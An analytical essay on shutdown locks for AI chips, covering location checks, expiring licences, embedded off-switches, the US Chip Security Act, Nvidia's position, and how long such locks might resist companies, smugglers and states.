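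Researchers also propose shutdown locks for reasons other than export controls. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie argues that the risks from AI could change quickly. For example, a leading laboratory might discover that a typical way of developing AI produces systems that seek power and could develop biological weapons. A government that learned this might want to stop such work quickly, including on chips in places it does not control. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviews 20 mechanisms that governments might use and describes a proposal for a worldwide "pause button" that would rely partly on licences and limits in the chips.

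### Locating, limiting and stopping

A chip could prove its location, restrict how its operator uses it, or shut down completely. These functions need different technology, but people often conflate them in public debate.

To locate a chip, a server in a known place sends it a challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is close. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it, so it cannot be in Beijing, which is about 4,500 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because the network may have been busy or the operator may have delayed the answer.

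In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, judged that software could verify chips' locations in the near future at fairly low cost. According to Ansari, the estimated cost was under $1 million over several years, with a few dozen servers around the world.

Even a perfect location check would not show who is using the chip, because a Chinese company can rent time on a chip in Malaysia. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced a rule on this kind of remote access, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

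Like Nvidia's mining limit, some proposed locks for AI chips would restrict what a chip does. One would cap the number of calculations. Another would slow the exchange of data with chips outside an approved group, so that operators could not link enough chips to train a very large model. Ansari rates the second idea as speculative when the restriction is in the chip itself. Training methods that need less communication are improving fast, and start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

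A shutdown lock can build on a location check. Ansari describes "region locking", which would disable a chip whose location could not be verified. A law requiring location checks would therefore put one part of a shutdown lock in place, even if lawmakers did not intend the rest.

### Expiring licences and kill signals

A kill signal stops a device that would otherwise keep running, as apparently happened to the combines stolen from Melitopol. Petrie rejects this approach for AI chips because an "off" command cannot reliably reach chips that are in unknown places, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet.

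An expiring licence reverses the default, so that the chip stops unless someone keeps giving it permission to run. In Petrie's design it works like this:

1. The chip starts with a usage allowance of zero, so it cannot do useful work when the power comes on.
2. It generates a nonce, a random number meant to be used once, and sends it to the authoriser, probably through the operator. The authoriser might be a national regulator or a group of countries.
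3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with its private key and sends the licence back.
4. The chip checks the signature with the matching public key and checks that the licence fits the nonce. If both are right, it adds a set amount to the allowance.
5. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. When none is left, the chip stops until a new licence arrives.

The nonce prevents an operator from using the same licence twice. If a million chips each contained 10,000 separate licence checks, and each check received two licences a day for five years, the chips would use about 36.5 trillion nonces. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, so the chance that a new one would match any earlier one is about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>.

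The allowance is a number of operations rather than days, so the chip does not need a clock that an operator could turn back. An operator cannot save the allowance by switching the chip off, because the allowance resets to zero when the chip restarts.

| Event | Chip with a kill signal | Chip with an expiring licence |
|---|---|---|
| The operator cuts the connection | Keeps running | Stops when the allowance runs out |
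| The network fails by accident | Keeps running | Stops if the failure outlasts the allowance |
| A thief copies the authoriser's private key | The thief can stop chips | The thief can keep chips running |
| Someone destroys every copy of the key | Nobody can stop the chips | The chips stop for good |

The size of the allowance determines how fast the lock works. If each licence covers seven days of full use and the authoriser refuses to renew it, an operator who has just received one can carry on for a week. An honest operator who loses the connection has the same week to restore it. Smaller allowances would stop a hostile operator sooner but would disable more honest ones by mistake. The diesel derate lost much of its political support through mistakes of this kind. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriered storage devices as a backup.

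### Licensing in firmware

The fastest way to introduce expiring licences would be to add them to the firmware of chips that already check signatures, as Petrie proposed in 2024. Ansari cites a report from the research organisation RAND that describes a similar scheme. When the licence runs out, the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance, so a one-day job would take more than three months.

Several parts of a shutdown lock already exist. Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip, accepts only signed firmware, has secret keys fused into it at the factory, and can prove to an outside party what it is running. Intel sells a product, Intel On Demand, that unlocks processor features by licence. Ansari concludes that licensing built on these parts needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

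Ansari puts a version that could resist a hostile government with physical access to the chips in a lower category, for ideas that are plausible but lack a working prototype. The RAND report warned that Nvidia's existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Petrie now concedes that a sophisticated physical attack on a single point of failure could defeat firmware licensing. The Xbox One had such a point in its security processor, which attackers defeated by causing two well-timed errors.

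### A sealed enclosure

Petrie and three colleagues have proposed FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a design that puts a second processor, called the guarantee processor, in a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI chip. All data going in or out passes through the guarantee processor, which can count the chip's calculations, check its licence and keep records for an inspector. If sensors detect someone breaking in, the system erases its secrets and can blow fuses that permanently disable the chip.

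The IBM 4758, the security module used by banks, showed that a sealed enclosure can work. But an AI chip would have to get far more heat out through the enclosure than a bank's module does, and exchange far more data through it with neighbouring chips. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much slower a chip would run if all its data passed through a second processor.

FlexHEG is a design that has not yet been built. According to Ansari, its designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they say early ones "may need to compromise on security" and that achieving a high standard of physical protection could take several years. They also doubt that a chip could determine on its own whether its operator was obeying a full set of rules, partly because countries would see that as violating their sovereignty. Ansari adds that the guarantee processor is again a single point of failure,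 though designers can concentrate their defences on it.

### Thousands of switches in one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches* proposes spreading the lock through the whole chip. Each of several thousand small circuits, called security blocks, would run its own licence check and control some simple but essential task, such as adding numbers or routing data. A block without a valid licence would not do its task, which would spoil the chip's results.

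Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie would put the transistors that check the licence right next to the ones that do the essential work, so that anyone trying to cut out the licence check would risk destroying the essential transistors too.

It is unclear how many blocks an attacker would have to defeat, because Petrie writes in one place that it would be all of them and in another that it would be the majority. Suppose a chip has 1,000 blocks, and disturbing the power fools each one 99 times out of 100, independently of the others. The chance of fooling all 1,000 at the same moment is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about one in 23,000. The chance of fooling at least 501 is almost 100%. Which figure applies depends on whether an operator can route work around the parts of a chip that remain locked, and Petrie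 wants auditors to check the layout for such routes.

Using many blocks also gives no protection against an error that they all share. A thousand copies of a faulty check would fail in the same way, and a thief with the signing key could satisfy every block at once. To address shared errors, Petrie proposes mixing several designs in each chip, including some that can resist quantum computers and some that use no cryptography.

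The version of the block without cryptography could weaken with age. It holds 10,000 secret bits, which the authoriser also knows, and each month it requires a random 50 of them. After about 100 licences over five years, an operator who had recorded every answer could know half the secret, and therefore about 25 of the next 50 bits. Guessing the other 25 could take up to 2<sup>25</sup> attempts, or about 34 million. If the block allows one guess a second, that could take a little over a year.

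This design also exists only on paper, and Petrie acknowledges its limits. Chip companies would have to cooperate, and a mistake in the blocks could disable honest operators' chips. The owner of a data centre that is deliberately cut off from the internet might worry about sending the nonces out, since the same channel could carry stolen data. The stated goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so the design would not have failed if someone unlocked a few dozen.

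Ansari is not convinced that the blocks can stay so small. Smartcards and payment terminals needed extra circuitry to hide their power use and detect disturbances, and 40,000 transistors seem barely enough once a designer adds those defences.

Any design that needs new silicon will also arrive slowly. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that such chips would take another four years to become widespread. A company that started in December 2026 would have its first chips with a switch between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and such chips would become common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Chips made to older designs would have no switch.

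### Who would attack the lock?

Ansari objects to calling a chip simply "tamper-proof" and sorts the likely attackers into three tiers by what they could do.

| Attacker | What Ansari expects them to manage | What the lock has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding licence costs or reporting rules | Mostly attacks on software: weak firmware checks, errors in the licence check, disguised work | Make evasion cost more than compliance |
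| Well-funded groups outside government, in countries that tolerate them | Also fault injection, and learning secrets from a chip's power use or radio emissions, on selected chips | Make evasion cost more than compliance |
| Governments with specialist chip laboratories | Also altering circuits and reverse-engineering whole chips, or sabotaging the design or manufacture | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

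Ansari argues that even governments could not economically alter thousands of chips one by one. Sabotage at the factory would be more serious because it could affect an entire production run.

Ansari's argument seems right for attacks that need skilled work on every chip. But a laboratory that takes apart a few chips may find a flaw that all the chips share, and exploiting it on each one might then be cheap. The argument is therefore strongest for designs whose blocks actually differ, and weaker for firmware licensing.

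An attacker's motive also doesn't predict its budget as neatly as the tiers suggest. A large AI developer is a commercial company, but it could afford anything in the middle row and perhaps some of what governments do. Petrie plans for a secret project with a billion-dollar budget, and treats a government openly unlocking its own chips as a harder case that the design would ideally survive.

Ansari's standard for governments comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material. Evidence of tampering is useful if inspectors can get into the building and other countries will act on what they find. Such evidence would do little about smuggled chips in unknown locations or a government that no longer cares about being caught.

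### What Congress is about to require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, that version required high-performance AI chips already under export control to have "chip security mechanisms" before a company could ship them. These could include regular check-ins with a server to confirm a chip's location. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. A news report reposted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* noted that the bill left room for further measures, including remote kill switches.

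The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's main requirement. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce must require a security mechanism on any covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether the chip has been illegally diverted, as far as is practicable with techniques feasible on the day the law takes effect.

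The definition of a chip security mechanism covers software, firmware, hardware and periodic audits at the customer's site, and the Commerce Department chooses among them. A programme of inspections would therefore meet the main requirement without any change to the chips. That requirement applies when a chip changes hands or crosses a border, so chips already installed abroad seem to be exempt unless they are transferred or moved to another country.

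Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, thinks the bill is too weak and too slow. Periodic inspections need not be unannounced, so a smuggler could move chips before the auditors arrived. As for speed, the bill's text would give the department until the end of December 2027 if the bill became law at the end of December 2026.

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put the Chip Security Act and two other measures aimed at China into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Scott signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cited Politico. Scott's approval was the last the measures needed, according to Faisal (2026, *US Congress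 Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law, but the final text was still unpublished on 4 December.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assessed location checks in September 2026. Its *Tracking AI Chips* recommends that an independent organisation certified by the Commerce Department send timed signals to chips, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. CSET's researchers expected the system to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". They were less enthusiastic than IAPS, and warned that policymakers had paid too little attention to the method's significant shortcomings.

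CSET put the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would usually be enough to show which country each chip went to, as Senator Elizabeth Warren told the hearing she wanted to know, but not to tell an approved data centre from an unapproved one across town.

### Nvidia in public and in private

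Nvidia has opposed kill switches outright. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He was responding to some American lawmakers who wanted more control over exported chips, and to China's internet regulator, which had demanded documents about a backdoor it alleged was already in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* covered the denial. Nvidia had a commercial reason to reject the idea publicly, since Chinese customers who believed the allegation might buy elsewhere.

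Nvidia has shifted its position on location checks. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had been far more confident in technical discussions. He remembered their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relayed the interview and noted that Nvidia had put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

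Foster wants the bill to pass, so his memory alone would be modest evidence, but Nvidia's actions support it. On 30 November, 18 days after the interview appeared, the company said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of its chips. IANS reported that the results would be available for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start. Nvidia would also be checking on its own customers, a conflict of interest that CSET's independent operator would avoid.

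None of this implies that Nvidia has accepted an off-switch. Foster's account concerns tracking, and so does the November rule.

### Is the switch itself a weakness?

Reber's main objection was that an enemy could try to capture any control that lets one party disable Nvidia's processors, which are in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. His example was the Clipper Chip, an American plan from the 1990s for an encryption chip to which the government would have access. Nvidia also rejects the common comparison between kill switches and the feature that lets an owner wipe a lost phone. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) summarises its argument that the phone's owner can turn that feature off and the manufacturer can repair it, but that neither is possible with a switch built into the silicon.

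Part of this objection applies only to kill signals. A chip with an expiring licence accepts no "stop" command, so an intruder could not disable it by sending one. The intruder would have to block renewals until the allowance ran out or destroy the authoriser's keys. A lock limited to the most powerful AI chips would also not affect most radar sets and cars, though it would affect the supercomputers on Reber's list.

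The keys remain a target, and Petrie's defences against one threat can worsen another. Keeping several encrypted copies in different countries protects against destruction but gives thieves more places to try. Requiring several independent parties to sign each licence makes theft harder, but if all of them must agree, any one can stop the chips by refusing. Requiring any three of five parties to sign is a compromise, because a thief would need three keys and the chips would keep running if two signatories dropped out.

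Nvidia's point about repairs is harder to answer. Petrie would wire the authoriser's public key into the circuit so that nobody could alter it after manufacture, but this would also prevent anyone from replacing it if the matching private key were stolen. He suggests limiting the damage by giving each batch of chips a different key, though each new key would require changing the patterns the factory uses to print the chip. Firmware licensing would be easier to repair, but Petrie admits that it would also be easier to attack.

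Good key management would not satisfy a country that objects to another country controlling the shutdown mechanism. Ansari rates remote disablement as politically speculative even if the engineering succeeds, because it would give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, leverage over everyone who imports chips. The IAEA works with the consent of its members and has no power to turn off a reactor. FlexHEG's designers suggest that a licence could require approval from all or most of an agreed group of governments. Nobody has worked out in detail who would belong to the group, or what would happen to the chips if its members could not agree.

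## How long a shutdown lock on AI chips might hold

The operator of AI chips with a shutdown lock would keep renewing the licence and running the chips, perhaps for years, before any government wanted to stop them. In an emergency, the lock would then have to keep the chips stopped for hours, weeks or months. Whether it held would depend largely on what the operator had done during those years.

### Before the order and after it

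Suppose a company installs 10,000 locked chips in January 2030, its engineers need 18 months to find a way to break the lock, and a regulator stops renewing the licences in January 2033. If the engineers start work only when the renewals stop, the chips stay off until July 2034. If they started when the chips arrived, they have had a working method since July 2031, and the chips stay off only for as long as it takes to apply that method.

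How long a lock takes to be broken for the first time matters mainly for the period before a shutdown order. If a lock takes four years to break and the order comes in year five, the lock may do little against a well-prepared operator.

An AI company could work out how to break the lock in the years before a shutdown order. Its chips would be running normally, so it would lose no computing while its engineers ruined a few spares. It would also have no reason to use the break early, unlike miners and truck owners, whose locks were already costing them money. The company could leave its other chips untouched until the order came, so an inspector who examined all of them before then would find nothing wrong.

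Once the government orders a shutdown, the outcome depends on how fast the operator can unlock its chips. A program could unlock the whole cluster within hours. If each chip needed two hours of a technician's time, 50 technicians working eight-hour days would take 50 days to unlock 10,000 chips. Requiring physical work on each chip therefore gives the government more time and raises the operator's costs.

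An operator who had saved up licences might not need to break the lock straight away. Petrie's 2024 firmware design lets a chip store several licences so that a late renewal does not interrupt its work. The paper's example licence covers 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which would last nearly a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100. Twenty saved licences would keep the chip running for four and a half months after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes that regulators demand proof from the chip that it has used its old licences before they issue more.

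The years before a shutdown is ordered also give the manufacturer time to find flaws and repair them in firmware. If the regulator licenses only chips with the latest repair, an operator's secret method of defeating the lock could stop working shortly before it is needed, though any flaw in the silicon itself would remain.

### What a 10,000-chip cluster would gain

Rental prices give a rough value for each day that a chip keeps running. In mid-October, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour, or about $66 a day, according to an index of transactions cited in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53 an hour. The newer B300 rented for $10.85 an hour in late November, or about $260 a day, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), though this implied price may differ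 from what customers paid.

The table shows what an operator would gain by keeping the chips running after a shutdown order, before subtracting any costs.

| Time running after the order | Per H100 | 10,000 H100s | Per B300 | 10,000 B300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $460 | $4.6 million | $1,823 | $18 million |
| 90 days | $5,918 | $59 million | $23,436 | $234 million |
| 365 days | $24,002 | $240 million | $95,046 | $950 million |

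Nvidia's mining limit cost the owner of an RTX 3060 $2.28 a day. Stopping an H100 would cost its operator about 29 times as much, or roughly $66 a day. The farm with 1,000 cards gained $410,000 by running them at full speed for 180 days. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would earn that in about fifteen hours.

The break-even condition limits what each operator could profitably spend on finding a break. If unlocking cost $1,000 per chip and the H100 cluster then ran for 90 days, the operator would profit as long as finding the break cost less than about $49 million. The mining farm's limit was about $380,000. An operator with $49 million to spend could pay for several teams and accept that most of them would fail.

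Microsoft tried to make unlocking each Xbox One cost more than a player would gain from it. To apply the same rule to a year-long shutdown, a designer would need to make unlocking an H100 cost more than $24,000. That is close to the price of a new one, which Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) put at $25,000 to $35,000 in July.

The threat model for the embedded design is an attacker with a secret billion-dollar project. At these prices, the attacker would have to run about 42,000 H100s, or 10,500 B300s, for a year to recover the billion dollars, even if unlocking each chip cost nothing.

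Rental prices are an imperfect measure of an owner's motive to break a lock. They change quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. Rent also has to cover electricity and staff, so the operator's profit would be smaller than the table suggests. But if an order stopped many chips at once, the remaining ones would become much more expensive to rent. A state racing a rival might not care about the rental price, while a cloud company would struggle to advertise chips that the government had ordered it to stop.

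### Smuggling as evidence of motive

People already take large legal risks to obtain these chips. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people with illegally selling AI servers to Chinese customers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The prosecutors alleged that a senior Nvidia manager was the central figure in the scheme, which involved 130 B300 servers. If each server held the usual eight chips, the total would be 1,040.

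American authorities have brought larger cases. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* covered the arrest of a technology company's owner accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) described the alleged use of legitimate-looking companies, relabelled goods and transit points in Southeast Asia.

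Estimates of the whole smuggling trade come largely from people who want tighter controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, says 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion were smuggled to China in 2024, or about $36,000 to $50,000 per chip. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), which argues for the Chip Security Act, cites $2.5 billion in sales of smuggled chips. The court cases are better evidence than either total, although most of what they describe is still only alleged.

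These cases show that buyers want the chips badly, but not that smugglers could defeat a lock. The chips they moved had no off-switch, and the methods described were mostly false paperwork and front companies. Those methods would still be useful under a licensing scheme because, as Petrie points out, a smuggler would have to apply for licences under false pretences. Someone who can invent a convincing customer for an export form may be able to do the same for a licence application, so the regulator's checks might fail before the lock on the chip does.

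The Taiwanese case also suggests that insiders are a danger. If prosecutors are right, a senior Nvidia employee helped smugglers despite having a well-paid job to lose. An employee with access to firmware or signing keys could do far more damage than one who diverted 130 servers.

Smuggling could also help operators prepare to break the lock. Engineers need chips to practise on, and no inspector would expect to find a smuggled chip in the engineers' laboratory.

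### Pressures that would shorten its life

A state could assign far more people to breaking a lock than any console maker has faced. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a country that openly breaks a treaty and assigns thousands of technical experts to look for flaws. If they found a flaw in the lock's logic, they might exploit it on all of the country's chips. A physical method would spread more slowly, at a rate that depended on how often it worked, how long each chip took, and how much equipment the country had.

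*Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches*, an undated forum post, suggests that anti-tampering devices would probably not be much of an obstacle to a state with easy access to the chips. The post deals mainly with chips that destroy themselves when they detect a break-in. A commenter suggested putting the lock inside the AI chip, and thought that removing locks scattered through the silicon might be about as hard as manufacturing the chip. The post's author then became more hopeful about this approach.

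False shutdowns could turn honest operators against the lock, as false derates did with truckers. A large training run uses thousands of chips together, so one stopped chip can hold up the rest. If each chip wrongly stopped once in 100,000 days (about 274 years), a cluster of 10,000 would be interrupted every ten days on average. If a lost connection outlasted all the chips' licences, the whole H100 cluster would stop, costing about $658,000 a day.

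The forum post gives the example of a chip that destroys itself when it overheats, because overheating could be a sign of attack. An attacker could sabotage the air conditioning, and after replacing the data centre's chips five times, an executive might give up on anti-tampering altogether. Expiring licences need not destroy anything, but false stops would create the same pressure. A cloud company that lost several days of work to them would lobby for longer licences or an emergency override, and either would weaken the lock when a real shutdown order came.

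### Reverse engineering with AI

AI could make it easier to find ways to break these locks. Hackers have already jailbroken the Nintendo Switch 2 with help from OpenAI's Codex. AI agents are well suited to reconstructing source code from a compiled program, because they can automatically check their work against the original program.

Someone studying a chip's firmware could use a similar check, but only with a readable copy. Even then, they might find nothing to exploit. Attackers eventually read the Xbox One's start-up program, but it barely helped them because the code had no bugs.

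AI might also help find weaknesses in the signatures a chip uses to recognise a genuine licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* notes that experts are still reviewing the public-key methods meant to resist quantum computers. If one of these methods failed after a designer wired it into the silicon, nobody could remove it from chips already sold. Petrie's mix of different blocks is meant to survive such a failure.

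AI seems likely to reduce the work of finding a way to break a lock much more than the work of applying it to each chip, because AI can analyze code around the clock but people still have to do any physical work. AI is therefore a greater threat to firmware-only licensing, where one software flaw could unlock every chip, than to a design that requires separate work on each one.

Manufacturers can use the same models to check a lock before selling it, but they can't check it against models that come out later. If a chip designed in 2027 were still running in 2033, attackers could use better models developed up to six years after its design. The manufacturer could improve the firmware in that time but not the silicon.

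### Advantages the older locks lacked

AI chips are much easier to keep track of than trucks or consoles. Only a handful of developers train frontier systems, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* says they typically use a large number of chips, sometimes more than 100,000 H100s. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) expects a census to cover a very high share of existing chips, because a few multinational companies hold most of them in a limited number of large data centres. By contrast, the EPA found trucks with deleted emissions controls in about 83% of American counties.

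A secret data centre is harder to count because a government could make companies under its control falsify their records. But it would still use a lot of power and give off heat, and Ansari notes that infrared imaging can detect that heat from a distance.

Inspectors could find altered chips by checking a random sample. If an operator had altered 500 of 10,000 chips, an inspector who checked 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, provided the alteration was visible. *International Security Applications* also proposes using tamper-resistant cameras, keeping a log of when each chip was off, and treating any unexplained gap as suspicious.

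None of this would reveal a method the operator had developed but not yet used. The paper's proposal to send failed chips to a trusted facility for destruction may be the most useful measure against secret preparation, because an engineer could otherwise report a working chip as broken and practise on it. It would not stop a state from practising on smuggled chips.

Employees could expose preparations that inspectors miss. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include whistleblowers among six ways of checking compliance, but warn that the result depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. Suppose 50 people know about a plan, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it each year. The chance that at least one does so is about 39% in the first year and 63% over two. A way of defeating the lock that needs many technicians is therefore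 harder to keep secret, but the company could wait until the shutdown order before telling most of them.

Owners' dependence on the manufacturer would help a lock hold most in a long shutdown. Petrie suggests that chipmakers could require licensing firmware as a condition of the warranty, and that governments could favour compliant owners who want to buy more chips. An operator who broke the lock would lose both benefits and would have to buy replacements for failed chips on the black market. But a cluster can run for several months without new firmware, just as mining machines ran on old drivers, so these losses would matter little to someone who needs only one more training run.

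Petrie's firmware design ties each licence to one chip's unique identity, which would stop operators from sharing licences. The embedded design can check signatures without storing any secret on the chip. The secret worth stealing would be the authoriser's private key, which should never be in the operator's building, unlike the shared key in a pay-television card.

For a company with assets and named directors, the legal risk could outweigh every other amount in the calculation. If being caught would cost a cloud company $1 billion in penalties and lost business, and the chance of being caught was one in five (both numbers are invented), the expected loss would be $200 million, more than three times what the H100 cluster would gain in 90 days. The same threat would do little more to deter a smuggler, who already risks prison for having the chips, and almost nothing to deter a state acting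 on its own territory.

A shutdown lock is also more likely to hold if someone other than the operator guards the building, because noticing a break-in is much easier than making one impossible. The forum post describes chips kept in something like a military base, where the lock only has to slow a thief down while others respond.

### Does the record of older locks apply?

How long older locks lasted is probably a poor guide to how long a lock on AI chips would hold. Many of the older products were cheap and sold in the millions, and hobbyists did much of the early work on breaking console locks for pleasure. Few hobbyists can afford to ruin an H100. An off-switch might go years without a public break simply because so few people outside large organisations have a chip to experiment on.

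A lack of publicly known breaks would be poor evidence that a shutdown lock on AI chips was strong, because an AI company or a government that broke the lock would keep the break secret until it was needed. The public would then know of no break until the day a shutdown was ordered.

How earlier locks failed is a better guide to AI chips than when they failed. AI chips use signed firmware and secure boot, as consoles did, and Nvidia has made mistakes before. It released a signed driver that lacked most of the mining limit, sold Nintendo a processor with a permanent flaw, and had source code stolen. It has had years to learn from these errors, and none of them involved the security hardware in its current AI chips. Still, any lock that relies on one company's signatures can fail if that company signs the wrong file, as happened with the mining limit.

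Bank security modules are a more encouraging precedent, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found only limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice.

The older record is therefore a better guide to firmware-only licensing, which closely resembles the locks on consoles, than to embedded blocks, which have no close precedent. It shows that a skilled team working in secret, with access to the hardware, can often find a flaw in a conventional design within a year or two. The Xbox One is the important exception, and much of its protection was built into the silicon.

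### Judgements for three operators

The periods in this table are the author's inferences, not measurements or published forecasts. The author assumes that the operator has had the chips for three years when the order comes, that each licence lasts a week, and that nobody has stolen the authoriser's keys. Each period starts when the last licence runs out.

| Operator | Firmware-only licensing | Embedded blocks | Published expert view |
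|---|---|---|---|
| Law-abiding cloud company | For as long as the company accepts the order as lawful | The same | Ansari: current techniques can in principle deal with most attacks by companies |
| Smuggler with a few thousand chips | Months or longer if no packaged tool exists, days if one does | Probably a year or more | Petrie: physical attacks on firmware licensing may be hard to repeat on thousands of chips |
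| State | Days or weeks | Probably months for most of a large fleet, but days if it has found a shared flaw | Baker and colleagues: controls on the chip are likely to be circumventable until research advances |

The experts quoted discuss how difficult the lock would be to defeat, but none estimates how many months or years it would hold. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts for a study of ways to verify compliance, not how long an off-switch would last, so their judgement applies only indirectly.

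The design of the lock hardly matters for a law-abiding cloud company, because the company would go to court or to its government, as farmers eventually did over Deere's software, before it tried to break the lock on its own chips. A shutdown order would almost certainly hold for a few weeks, but one that lasted a year, after a history of false shutdowns, would face serious pressure from lawyers and politicians. This row would no longer apply to a company that came to regard the order as illegitimate.

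A smuggler probably could not afford to develop a break alone and would more likely buy a tool from someone else. At $2.74 an hour, 2,000 H100s would earn about $12 million in 90 days, less than a serious attack on the silicon might cost. Packaged tools for breaking several conventional locks appeared within a few years, so there is a fair chance that one for firmware-only licensing would exist after three years. Embedded blocks should make such a tool much less useful if every chip needs delicate work. In that case, the smuggler's best hope would probably be false licence applications, and the lock's effectiveness would depend on how well the regulator checked them.

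A government planning for an emergency should assume that a state that has had firmware-licensed chips for three years has a way to defeat the lock ready, even though it might not. A shutdown order would still cause some disruption while technicians applied the method, and it might reveal that the state had been preparing to defy it. But the order would be unlikely to stop a training run for long.

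Embedded blocks have a real chance of holding against a state for months, because opening a few chips in a laboratory would not restart 10,000 of them. This estimate holds only if the blocks differ enough that no single flaw opens them all, and if nobody has tampered with the design or the factory. It is the least certain judgement in the table, since nobody has built such a chip. Petrie wanted researchers independent of the chipmakers to attack even the simpler firmware version before release. Embedded blocks would need a longer and better-funded trial, because few hobbyists could afford to test them and a state that found a flaw would have strong reason to keep it secret.
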